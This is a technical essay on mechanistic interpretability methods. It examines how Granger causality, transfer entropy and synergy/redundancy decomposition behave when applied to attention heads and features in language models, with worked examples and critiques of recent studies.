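Let head A be in an early layer and head B in a later one, and reduce the output of each to one number. Three independent properties of the text vary from prompt to prompt: $u$, which belongs to a token that both heads respond to, has variance 1, while $v$ and $x$ each have variance 0.25. Head A computes $u + v$. Head B either reads A's output, so that $B = A + x$, or bypasses A and reads the token directly, so that $B = u + x$. The Granger index from A to B depends on what the test conditions on:

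| Conditioning set | B reads A | B bypasses A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.79 | 1.02 |
| The shared token ($u$) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Everything A reads ($u$ and $v$) | 0 | 0 |
| The full residual stream entering B's layer | 0 | 0 |

With no conditioning, A seems to influence B even when B bypasses it, and so would any other head that responds to the same token. At the other extreme, B is a function of the residual stream entering its layer, at all the positions it reads. Conditioning on all of that leaves nothing for A to explain, or for any other earlier component, whether or not B uses it. (Strictly, the Granger index in the bottom row is undefined, because no error remains with or without A, but the transfer entropy is 0.)

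The guide's formula gives the same zeros as the third row. It conditions on everything that could influence B except A. If that includes the token embeddings and the components before A, it includes everything that determines A. The conditioning then leaves no variation in head A, and the same is true of any other component tested as the source.

When B reads A, head A is B's only source of $u$ and $v$, and ablating it would remove five-sixths of B's variance. Yet Mechanistic Validity's *C02 — Conditional Mutual Information* interprets high information combined with low conditional information as redundancy. An intervention avoids this problem by replacing the equation that produces a component's value with a constant, as Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)* explains. Once A is patched, it no longer depends on $u$ and $v$, so B changes only if B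 reads A.

Conditioning on $u$ alone gives the right answer in both cases. This works because A also varies with $v$, which the test omits and B can get only through A. If a different head supplied B with both $u$ and $v$, the recordings would be the same as if B read A, and no conditioning set could reveal the difference. A researcher would have to know most of the connections already to choose the right set.

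A small part of the residual stream is enough to make every score zero. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost all possible weights, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token position. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same vector. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets the conditions of the proof. At full precision, this one vector therefore identifies the whole prompt, and the prompt determines every activation in the network.

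No practical estimator can decode a prompt this way from a few examples, so real scores would usually be above zero. They would then depend on how much of the vector the estimator can use, which is unrelated to the wiring. With 40 prompts, a linear regression on GPT-2 small's 768-number vector fits perfectly whether or not it includes A, so A seems to add nothing. Without conditioning, an estimator with bins narrow enough to separate all 40 prompts makes every head seem to carry $\log_2 40$, or 5.3 bits, of information about every other head.

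Zeros of this kind are also easy to misread when the units are whole layers. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) assumes that, given one layer's state, the layer before it adds little information about the layer after it. When the state is the stream at all positions, the earlier layer adds exactly zero information, because each layer's input is the previous layer's output. This zero does not mean that influence runs mainly between neighbouring layers, since an early layer's output can stay in the stream until a much later layer uses it. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured direct effects between pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 70B by intervening on them, and notes that interacting layers are not necessarily close together.

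The two versions of the sensitivity score give different results for these two heads. The gradient version gives 1.25 when B reads A and 0 when it doesn't, which is correct. The regression version gives 0.83 and 0.64, so it finds strong influence even when B doesn't read A. Mechanistic Validity presents both as ways of estimating influence from observation alone, but a gradient uses the network's weights and amounts to a very small intervention on A.

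### A head has no past of its own

A Granger test measures whether adding X improves a prediction of Y from Y's own past. In the formula with $A_j^{\ell+k-1}$, that past is head $j$'s value in the previous layer. But head 3 in layer 6 and head 3 in layer 5 are different components with separate weights, and they share only an arbitrary number. A programmer could swap heads 3 and 7 in layer 5, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes, but the test for head 3 in layer 6 would then condition on a different head.

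The residual stream persists from layer to layer, but in GPT-2 small a single forward pass gives only 12 steps after the embedding. Each step follows a different rule because each layer has its own weights, yet a regression across layers would have to fit all 12 steps with the same coefficients.

The samples therefore have to come from many prompts, each giving one value of A and one value of B. There is no lag to choose and no history to condition on, so the analysis becomes an ordinary test of whether A and B are related given some other variables. The architecture determines the direction. Causation entropy suits this test better than transfer entropy because it does not require the target's own past in the conditioning set.

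Depth does produce a real time series in a looped transformer, where the same head runs on every pass. Training can also serve as the time axis. *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) treats each training sweep as a time step for a tensor network, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics. It calculates transfer entropy between "quantum masks", sets of spin values that change during training. Each mask has its own earlier values, but the result concerns how the masks change together during learning, rather than how one affects another while the network processes an input.

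Forty prompts are also very few. For one pair of heads, they give an 80 per cent chance of detecting an index of about 0.2 at the usual 5 per cent level. Testing 9,504 unrelated pairs at that level would produce about 475 false links. With a threshold strict enough to prevent this, the index would have to be about 0.7 for the same chance of detection.

Stability selection reduces the number of chance links, and some evidence from related work suggests that it helps. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that even exact causal scores vary greatly from one input to another. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods that filtered out components with unstable contributions did particularly well in a competition to locate circuits. But a false link caused by a shared input is stable, so stability selection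 would rarely remove it. When B bypasses A, the false link has an index of 1.02, and an unconditioned test on 20 random prompts would find it more than 99 per cent of the time.

### Edges that cannot exist

The fixed order of a transformer's layers provides a negative control, a check on cases where the right answer is known to be "no link". On a fixed text, any inferred edge from a later layer to an earlier one is false. To use this control, a researcher has to test both directions without building the layer order into the procedure, since a procedure that considers only permitted edges cannot produce an impossible one.

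An unconditioned test fails this control completely. It includes no past for either head, so its score is symmetric, and the index from B to A is also 1.79 when B reads A and 1.02 when it doesn't. Mechanistic Validity suggests that links in both directions probably come from a shared upstream cause. Here, that rule would dismiss the real link from A to B along with the false one from B to A.

A real forward link can produce a backward edge in the test's results. Pairs of heads in the same layer are a cleaner control, because neither head can influence the other. GPT-2 small has 792 such pairs. Suppose a test reports links for 8 per cent of these same-layer pairs and for 20 per cent of the pairs in which one head can influence the other. If shared inputs produce false links equally often in both groups, up to about 40 per cent of the links reported in the second group are false. This estimate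 is rough, because heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and may be unusually prone to false links.

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) found strong links between heads in the same layer. Xu recorded each head's largest attention weight on 2,000 inputs, marked it as above or below that head's median, and fitted a model that predicts each head's mark from the marks of all the others. In OLMo 1B, a small open language model, the clearest group was five heads whose links with each other were 5.8 times as strong as their links with other heads. All five are in the first layer, so none of these links can be an influence, even though the fitted model conditioned on every other head. Xu does not claim that the links are influences and used them only to propose groups for ablation.

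Ablating the five heads raised the model's prediction loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for five random heads from the same layer. The evidence that they form a circuit is weak, because the model got only 1 per cent of these examples right before the ablation and the comparison used only five random sets. However, groups from both ordinary models tested passed Xu's criteria on two kinds of text. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, the clustering was statistically significant, but ablating the chosen group improved the model's predictions.

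Some edges between token positions are also impossible, because a head at a later position cannot influence any head at an earlier one, even in a deeper layer. An edge from a deep layer to a shallow layer one position later is impossible too, provided that the model did not write the text. Tests are likely to report such edges anyway, because training makes the deep layers good at predicting the next token, so on human writing their activity helps predict how the shallow layers will respond to that token. If the model did write the text, the deep layers influenced the shallow ones through the tokens they helped select, and replaying the text later does not change that.

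A test can also pass the control by finding no edges, as it does when conditioned on the full residual stream. It should therefore also be checked against links it ought to find. The IOI circuit that Kevin Wang and others identified in GPT-2 small could provide them, since Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* lists as confirmed the claim that ablating the circuit damages performance on the task.

### Cost and yield beside current methods

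The guide's practical argument for using recordings is that they avoid interventions, whose number would grow with the square of the number of components. However, the number of statistical tests still grows at that rate. With 100 subsamples, GPT-2 small would need 950,400 estimates of conditional information, and 200 shuffles for each would bring the total to about 190 million.

A faster method would save little time on a model of that size. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, report that patching each head exactly takes seconds to minutes on the smaller models they tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took 97 minutes for the slowest task, while their own method, which learns which sets of heads to patch, took 14 to 16 minutes. Patching all 507,904 permitted pairs of heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 33 days at the speed of the 97-minute run.

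Gradients can already screen that many edges with little compute. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents edge attribution patching, which extends attribution patching from components to the edges between them without additional model runs. Its scores only roughly matched those from exact patching, explaining only 27 per cent of the variation in one small model. Even so, across three tasks it generally recovered known circuits better than ACDC, an automated method based on patching. Running ACDC on just the edges retained by the gradient scores improved the results further. This is the workflow the guide recommends, with gradients in place of transfer entropy as the screen.

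Later work has raised the standard that a Granger test would have to meet. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark of methods for locating circuits, found that the best were attribution methods and those that learn which components to keep. For subject-verb agreement, one of the guide's two intended tasks, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a single backward pass per example to pick out about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing all the other neurons in the model's feed-forward blocks with their average values left performance almost intact, while replacing those 200 nearly eliminated it. The paper also calculates the strength of links between individual neurons, so a Granger test would not be the only way to find such links with little compute.

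To improve on gradient scores, a depth-based Granger test would have to find real links that those scores miss, and nobody has yet shown that it does. Gradient scores do miss some links, such as those where a component's effect has levelled off and small changes make no difference. A researcher could check for an advantage by taking the links that only one of the two methods ranks highly and patching an equal number from each method's list.

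Patching experiments have to allow for backup components. The guide attributes a high statistical score with no effect under intervention to confounding on one page and to redundancy on another. In the IOI circuit, the main heads copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over when the main heads are disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the main heads as a group had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they held various sets of downstream heads at their normal values to prevent them from compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A researcher who patched the main heads once and let the backups respond would probably have discarded the most important heads in the circuit.

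## Attention heads recorded over generated tokens

The same attention head runs at every token, so it has past values along a text, but not across layers. A recording of 100 tokens gives an ordinary time series for each head, which a Granger test can use without special adaptation.

Two studies from 2026 recorded attention heads in large language models over generated tokens. They measured how much pairs of heads carry the same information about their next step, and how much information they carry only in combination. Both studies then ablated heads based on the results, but neither tested which heads influence which others.

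### Recording the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, studied models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek families. They gave each model 60 prompts, which ranged from correcting a sentence to writing a poem, and had it generate 100 tokens in reply. At each token they recorded the magnitude (L2 norm) of every attention head's output vector. In the DeepSeek mixture-of-experts model, they recorded the experts (the alternative feed-forward blocks) instead of the heads.

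Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, recorded the same quantity while models solved ten school-level maths problems from the GSM8K dataset in replies of up to 2,048 tokens. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and they repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and two other sizes of Qwen3. They rescaled each trace to mean 0 and variance 1 so that a head could not score highly just by producing long vectors.

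### Splitting what two heads predict

If two heads have values A and B at one token and A′ and B′ at the next, the mutual information between (A, B) and (A′, B′) measures how much information the first pair gives about the second. Integrated information decomposition, a method by Pedro Mediano and others, classifies this information by how the heads carry it at the current token and how they carry it at the next. Both classifications use the four categories of partial information decomposition: redundant, unique to A, unique to B and synergistic. The 16 combinations of a current and a later category are called atoms.

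Both studies use only two of the 16. Their redundancy score is the information that both heads carry now and both still carry at the next token. Their synergy score is the information that only the combination provides now and only the combination provides at the next token. (Other work uses the same words differently. *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (2026) calls a head redundant if it carries little information of any kind.)

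Calculating the atoms requires three choices, which Zhang and colleagues state in full. The lag is one token. The estimate is Gaussian, meaning that it depends only on correlations: two values with correlation $\rho$ share $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$ of information, so a correlation of 0.8 gives 0.51 in natural units. Finally, the redundancy score is the smallest of four quantities:

$$R = \min\{I(A;A'),\; I(A;B'),\; I(B;A'),\; I(B;B')\}$$

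Every other atom then follows by subtraction, because each mutual information between the heads' present and future values is a sum of atoms.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used the same software. Their methods section gives an older formula for redundancy, but Riedl and Rosas report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) that the Urbina-Rodriguez study used the minimum rule. Rosas is an author of both papers.

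Simple pairs of heads illustrate what the two scores measure. In the first three rows of the table, each head's value is 0.8 times its previous value plus new noise, and neither head influences the other. These rows differ only in how strongly A's noise correlates with B's, as it would if both heads responded to the same text. The last row reuses the first worked example of Granger causality, where A is the white noise and B is the series that follows it.

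| Pair | Redundancy | Synergy | Transfer entropy, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated heads | 0 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Noise correlation 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Noise correlation 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0 |
| A drives B | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Two unrelated heads get the highest synergy score, and a head that drives another gets zero on both scores.

The top row comes from the minimum rule. Each head provides 0.51 of information about the pair's next state. The rule compares only the amounts, so it treats them as the same information, even though A is informative only about A′ and B only about B′. The subtraction compensates with values of −0.51 for four atoms and 1.02 for the synergy atom, which equals the total information.

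Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the minimum rule can give nonzero redundancy for uncorrelated sources. They call the rule canonical for Gaussian variables, but the heads in this example are Gaussian and the problem still arises. They also recommend testing any analysis on small systems with known answers, including one, like the unrelated heads here, in which each source carries only unique information.

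Like the linear Granger index, the Gaussian estimate would miss exclusive-or, the standard example of synergy, and give it a score of zero.

This suggests that a high-synergy head can be described more simply as one whose output length is predictable from its own past and varies independently of other heads' lengths. It does not prove that the scores from real models are wrong, because real heads do not follow these equations. Anyone with the recordings could check the description by ranking the heads on those two properties and comparing the result with the published ranking.

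### Synergy in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues scored each head by averaging over all its pairs and all the prompts. They then ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the redundancy rank from the synergy rank. In all four model families, the units with the highest difference were concentrated in the middle layers, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. They call the middle group a synergistic core, after a similar finding in human brain scans.

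The pattern depends on training. In Pythia-1B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout training, it was absent at the earliest steps and appeared gradually, so the architecture alone cannot explain it. The cause could be a change in the heads or in the text they processed, because an untrained model writes gibberish. If each snapshot generated its own reply, as the general procedure implies, the traces from early snapshots came from text with no topic or grammar to make them persist. Running every snapshot on the same human-written text would separate the two explanations.

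Zhang and colleagues subtracted the scores instead of their ranks and found the same broad pattern in Qwen3-8B. The pattern was less regular in the other models. The synergistic region began early in the smallest Qwen model, alternated with redundant layers in Llama, and was broad and noisy in Gemma. Zhang and colleagues count all of these results as support because they claim only that synergy is concentrated somewhere inside the network and not in its outermost layers, which few profiles could contradict.

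### Removing the heads that score highly

The evidence so far is observational, but both studies also intervened. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off units one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and compared the damage with that from five random orders. They gave the damaged model the intact model's text and measured how far its next-token predictions diverged from the intact model's. Using the same text for both prevents one early difference from growing into a completely different reply. In all four models tested, removing units in order of synergy changed the predictions more than removing them in random order.

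They also added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the units and tested the models on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic quarter and least when it was in the most redundant quarter.

Zhang and colleagues removed heads cumulatively and measured accuracy on GSM8K. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell most when they started with the most synergistic heads, less with random heads, and least with the most redundant ones. They report that synergistic heads also mattered more than redundant ones in the three Qwen models and in Llama.

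Removing heads in order of score did more damage than removing them at random. The scores therefore contain some information about which heads matter, even though they are based on the lengths of vectors over only 100 tokens.

They do not show that synergy is why those heads matter. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, whereas the random heads come from every layer, so the comparison may only show that middle layers matter more for these tasks. That would be a useful finding, since some studies have found that models can lose middle layers with little harm, but it would not require decomposing information. Zhang and colleagues left the first and last layers out of their head ablations, which removes only the extremes. Xu compared ablating clustered heads with ablating random heads from the same layer. The same control would help here, as would matching the heads on how predictable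 their traces are.

Another test would be to choose pairs of heads by their pair scores, then ablate the heads separately and together. If two heads provide information only in combination, removing either one should do nearly as much damage as removing both. If they carry the same information, removing one should do little damage and removing both should do a lot. Neither study reports this test, so their ablations test each head's average score but not the pair scores that go into it.

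### Training only some of the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also asked whether training the synergistic heads improves a model more than training other heads. They updated only half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, choosing either the most synergistic, the most redundant or a random half. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to problems, they trained each version five times and scored each run by its best late checkpoint on MATH.

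The synergistic half did best, with a Hedges' g of about 5.0 over the redundant half and about 1.4 over the random half. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among runs, with a correction for small samples. A large g therefore shows that the difference was consistent, but the difference itself could still be small. A g of 5 would mean a gain of roughly five percentage points if runs typically differed by one point, but only half a point if they differed by a tenth of a point.

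When they instead trained the model to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning), the three versions did not differ significantly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning encourages memorisation, which any part of the network can do, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation, which needs synergy. Five runs per version are too few to show that supervised fine-tuning does not need synergy. With so few runs, the chance of detecting a difference reaches 80 per cent only when the difference is about twice the spread among runs, so the test could easily have missed an advantage as large as the one over random heads in reinforcement learning.

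Layer position is a confound here too, because the most synergistic half of the heads is mainly in the middle of the network, where reinforcement learning might work better for reasons unrelated to synergy.

Riedl and Rosas place evidence about synergy on a ladder that runs from detecting it to locating it, identifying its causal role, controlling it, and predicting new results. They put the ablations on the causal rung and the reinforcement learning on the control rung. These placements seem right for the heads, because intervening on them changed performance. They are a rung or two too high for synergy, because nobody varied synergy while holding the layer constant. Riedl and Rosas are more careful in their own guidelines, which state that a decomposition of correlations "alone does not license a causal reading" and that a pattern of joint behaviour need not come from a joint mechanism.

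### A ranking has no arrows

Swapping heads A and B doesn't change their synergy or redundancy scores, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues draw the pairs as undirected networks. The synergy network has shorter routes between heads on average, and the redundancy network divides into clearer clusters. Neither network can show which head drives which, and averaging over pairs also removes the information about which heads belong together.

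The full decomposition contains information about direction. The transfer entropy from head A to head B is the sum of four of the 16 atoms. These four measure information that only A, or only the two heads together, provides now and that both heads or only B will carry at the next step. Neither published score is one of them. The software calculates all 16 atoms at once, so both teams could have obtained a directed score for every pair from the same recordings by adding up the four atoms.

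No published study seems to have applied Granger causality to attention heads recorded over generated tokens. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces direction between tokens, but it uses attention weights, which specify what share of its input each position takes from each earlier one. These weights don't show which earlier head produced the information a head reads from those positions.

Zhang and colleagues obtained some directed results by skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the output of each later layer changed. In another version, they subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and reran only that layer. Removing middle layers tended to cause the largest changes. These interventions show which earlier layers a later layer depends on, so they could be used to check a directed measure computed on whole layers. The same experiment on heads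 would require far more runs.

### What the length of a vector leaves out

Both studies reduce each head's output, a vector that can have 128 entries, to its length, which does not register a change of direction. If a head copied names and its output vectors for "Mary" and "John" were equally long, a later head that depended entirely on the name would appear unrelated to it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the length cannot capture everything a head encodes.

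The length of a head's output depends on how many positions the head attends to, as well as on content. The output is a weighted average of vectors from those positions. If the head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ positions whose vectors are unrelated and have length 1, the average has a length of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. With a 20-token prompt and a 100-token reply, $n$ grows from 20 to 120, and the length falls from 0.22 to 0.09. All heads that spread their attention this way have the same downward trend, so any two of them will seem to share information. Subtracting each head's average trace, computed at each token position over many replies, would remove most of the trend, but rescaling each trace to mean 0 and variance 1 doesn't remove it.

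Both studies also measure the vector before the model multiplies it by the head's output weights. That multiplication can lengthen or shorten the vector, so a long vector does not necessarily make a large contribution to the residual stream.

Using the whole vector would avoid these problems but needs much more data. A regression that predicts one entry of B's output from the previous outputs of both heads would need 256 coefficients, and a reply of 100 tokens provides only 99 steps to fit them to. A practical compromise is to record a few numbers chosen for their meaning, such as how far the output points towards "Mary" rather than "John". The result then concerns only the information that the researcher chose to record. The flow measures for classifiers have a similar limit, since they follow one chosen message.

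The ablations only partly address this objection. They remove a head's entire output, so they can confirm that a head matters even if the length of its output described its activity poorly. But they cannot recover heads that the ranking missed because their output changed in direction rather than length.

### The text acts on every head

The text is a common driver of every head, so recording more heads does not remove its effect. For example, when a reply moves from prose to a list of numbers, traces throughout the network change together.

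Its influence also lasts for many tokens. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar a layer's activations at one position are to its activations at earlier positions in five language models. They compared full activation vectors, not the lengths of head outputs. The similarity faded slowly with distance, and more slowly in deeper layers.

They attribute this to content that persists in the text, such as its topic. To test this, they trained a small transformer on artificial sentences generated from a tree of hidden variables, each of which governs a known stretch of tokens. The similarity between positions dropped in steps at the distances where those stretches end. They also removed learned features that stayed active over long stretches of text in the five language models. Removing one such feature lowered the similarity within its stretch by 3 to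 13 per cent, while removing a briefly active feature lowered it by less than 1 per cent.

After Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted each text's average activation, persistence levelled off in roughly the second half of the network instead of continuing to rise with depth. In the two-head example, more persistent traces produce a higher synergy score even when the heads are unrelated. Differences in persistence between layers could therefore explain part of the synergy pattern, including in the middle layers, although nobody has measured the persistence of head lengths in the same models.

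Switching off a head leaves the text unchanged, so if the predictions change, the head affects them and the text is not a common driver behind the result. Ablation does not rule out the text as a common driver of the pair scores, which could come entirely from the text even if both heads affect the predictions.

### How much a hundred tokens can show

Persistence also reduces the amount of evidence in a short recording. If each value in a trace has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, 100 tokens provide about as much evidence on whether two traces are correlated as 22 independent observations. A researcher who treated the tokens as independent would find a significant correlation between two unrelated heads more than a third of the time.

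Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged over 60 prompts and over every pair that includes a given head, which removes much of this random error from the ranking but doesn't remove bias. Chance correlations always inflate estimates of mutual information, and they do so more for persistent traces, so the error can differ systematically from layer to layer. Zhang and colleagues allowed replies up to 20 times as long, but used only ten questions, all of the same kind.

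Riedl and Rosas recommend several checks for this sort of data. One is to cut each trace into blocks, shuffle them, and test whether the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. Shuffling the blocks preserves most of a trace's short-term persistence but breaks its alignment with other traces. Riedl and Rosas also advise trying at least one other lag, repeating the analysis with a different definition of redundancy, and reporting how the results vary with the amount of data. Neither of the two studies of heads reports a comparison with shuffled traces. In the example of the unrelated heads, this comparison would expose the problem, because shuffling would leave the synergy score almost unchanged.

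A directed test would make better use of short recordings, since it accounts for each trace's own past. With one lag and 100 tokens, a pairwise Granger test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an index of about 0.08. But 100 tokens are too few for full conditioning, because in a model with 1,024 heads, each equation would have 1,024 coefficients to estimate from only 99 steps. Pooling all 60 replies would provide 5,940 steps, enough to fit the equation, but this assumes that the heads relate to each other in the same way when the model corrects grammar and when it writes a poem.

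### Directed links between features

The closest thing to a Granger analysis of a language model along its tokens uses learned features instead of heads. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on 50 million tokens of activations from one layer of Pythia-160M. While learning the features, it also learns to predict each one from the others:

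$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{20} \sum_j B_{ij,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_j M_{ij}\, z_{t,j} + \text{noise}$$

Here $z_{t,i}$ is the value of feature $i$ at token $t$. The coefficients $B$ describe links from up to 20 tokens earlier, and $M$ describes links within the same token. A penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, as in the Lasso. Apart from the same-token links, this is a conditional Granger model with thousands of series. It can be fitted because there are 50 million tokens of data.

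The strongest links are easy to understand. A feature for nationalities, such as "Japanese", predicts one for nouns that often follow, such as "brands", with a coefficient of 0.81. In legal text, a feature for "appeals" predicts one for "affirmed", because the words tend to appear in that order. Fitting the features first and the links afterwards worked much less well than fitting them together. For a similar legal pair, the joint method gave a coefficient 20 times the typical spread of all the coefficients, while an ordinary regression on standard features gave one only about half the spread.

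These links, which Song and colleagues describe as causal relations between concepts, show which concepts tend to follow others in the text, as the model represents it. They cannot be direct influences within the network, because all the features come from the same layer, so in a fixed text the "appeals" feature has no path to the "affirmed" feature. Something in an earlier layer may affect both, or the wording of legal documents may produce the pattern by itself. To find an influence between features, the same regression would have to predict features in one layer from earlier tokens' features in a lower one.

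## When earlier-predicts-later supports a causal claim

The "appeals" feature in Pythia-160M helps predict the "affirmed" feature a few tokens later, although it has no way to influence it. In some systems this cannot happen, because Granger links and direct influences are the same thing. Angelis, Quinzan and colleagues (2023), in *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data*, prove this for a receiving series Y under three conditions:

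- Y's next value is a function of some of the recorded series, plus noise that is independent of everything that came before.
- No influence runs backwards in time.
- No other series influences Y within a single time step.

The function need not be linear, and it can change from step to step. Hidden drivers may act on several of the candidate causes, as long as they do not also act on Y.

Besides meeting these three conditions, each cause must vary at least slightly independently of the other recorded series. The circuit with two exact copies, worked by hand earlier, meets all three conditions, but the conditional test gives the real cause an index of 0 because its copy carries the same information. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) includes a non-degeneracy condition in its proof for this reason.

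A trained network meets some of these conditions and not others:

| Condition | All units recorded | Only some recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The recording includes every common driver | Yes, if it includes the input | Rarely |
| No influence acts within one time step | Yes along layers, no along tokens | The same |
| Each source varies independently of the rest | No, unless someone adds noise | Often, but hidden units supply the variation |
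| Influences do not cancel | Not required for a fully conditional test | Required |
| The prediction model is correct | Only if it can reproduce the network's own calculation | Harder still, because part of the calculation is missing |

### Why recording everything is not enough

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a neural network as a causal model whose only outside source of variation is its input. The input determines every activation. Recording the input and all the units therefore accounts for common drivers, but it leaves no unit with independent variation. Recording only some of the units restores this variation, but it comes from the unrecorded units, any of which may drive both X and Y. Sampling tokens at random does not help much, because each sampled token reaches every unit.

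An experimenter can meet both conditions by recording everything and adding a little independent noise to each unit. Adding noise is an intervention, but one set of runs is enough, because the noise perturbs all the units at once and a regression can separate their effects.

Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, give an example of how a system without noise can mislead:

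$$X_t = 3.9\,X_{t-1}(1 - X_{t-1}), \qquad Y_t = 3.7\,Y_{t-1}(1 - Y_{t-1} - 0.2\,X_{t-1})$$

X acts on Y, but Y does not act on X. X can still be calculated exactly from two successive values of Y. If Y goes from 0.4 to 0.74, X must have gone from 0.5 to 0.975. Butler and colleagues conclude that a Granger test would find a link from Y to X. I think it would do so only if the prediction model is imperfect. X's last value already determines its next one, so adding Y cannot improve a model that fits this relationship exactly. A perfect model would also miss the real link from X to Y, because Y's last two values are enough to predict its next one.

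If X acts on Y through an unrecorded unit, X still influences Y, but not directly, as *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* points out. If the unrecorded unit drives both X and Y, X may not influence Y at all.

### Timing, cancellation and the model

When each token of a text is a time step, a head in layer 2 can influence a head in layer 10 within the same step. This influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, so the researcher can add the current values of units in earlier layers to each head's regression.

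Cancellation can hide an influence completely. *Causality for VARMA processes with instantaneous effects* (2025) gives the standard example, in which X acts on Z directly with weight $\gamma$ and also through a mediator M, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\gamma + \alpha\beta = 0$, X and Z are independent. In a version spread over time, X acts on M after one step and M acts on Z after another, with $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -0.4$. X has variance 1, and M and Z each have noise of variance 0.25. The pairwise index from X to Z is 0, but conditioning on M raises it to 0.17. Ablating X does not change Z either, because it removes both routes at once. To detect the direct route, an experimenter has to change X while holding M at its normal value.

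Exact cancellation has probability zero if the weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. Trained weights are not drawn this way, and later layers may learn to remove what earlier layers added, so near-cancellation could be fairly common.

The prediction model can introduce error even in linear systems. When a few lags are enough to predict all the series together, a model that omits one series generally needs infinitely many. Barnett and colleagues therefore recommend deriving both prediction errors from one fit of the full model, because fitting two separate regressions adds bias and random error. If some units are unrecorded, the full model also needs extra lags for the same reason.

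### What a recording can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that recordings support only the lowest of Pearl's three levels of causal claim. If a layer's activations predict whether a language model will refuse a request, then refusal can be decoded from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, since an earlier layer could drive both the activations and the refusal. A claim about what would happen if someone changed the activations needs an intervention or explicit assumptions.

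Joshi and colleagues also rated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, and found that about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. That figure depends on how they classified verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as a claim about what would have happened otherwise, though many researchers who use the word may not mean that. They acknowledge this and call the exercise a pilot study.

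*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and others that, for almost all causal models, observations alone do not determine what interventions would do. The theorem by Angelis and colleagues is consistent with this, because it infers influence from prediction using assumptions that the recording cannot establish.

For a neural network, however, the architecture supplies several of the assumptions needed to read Granger results causally. It fixes the direction of influence, rules out many links and guarantees that nothing outside the input drives the units. Ordinary recordings still lack independent variation. So I think Joshi and colleagues are right about Granger results from trained networks, but because of this missing condition rather than a general rule that observations cannot support causal claims.

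Anil Seth, Adam Barrett and Lionel Barnett avoid most of this objection by claiming only that Granger causality describes directed dependence, not mechanism. In *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) treat describing dependence and modelling mechanism as complementary aims, and use dynamic causal modelling to compare models of the mechanism. Barnett and colleagues add that dynamic causal modelling can compare only a limited set of hypotheses, so it is unsuitable for exploration, whereas a Granger analysis can start without any hypotheses.

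This is a good defence of the index as a description. Barrett and Barnett also call it a measure of "causal effect", which is harder to accept, because in the common-driver circuit the index is high even though ablating X has no effect on Y. They do say that the measure is only approximate if the process is not a straightforward autoregression with white-noise residuals, and a trained network is far from that. Stokes and Purdon complain that many papers report Granger results without the fitted model. A different model could give different results, so anyone who publishes a Granger graph of a network should publish the model too.

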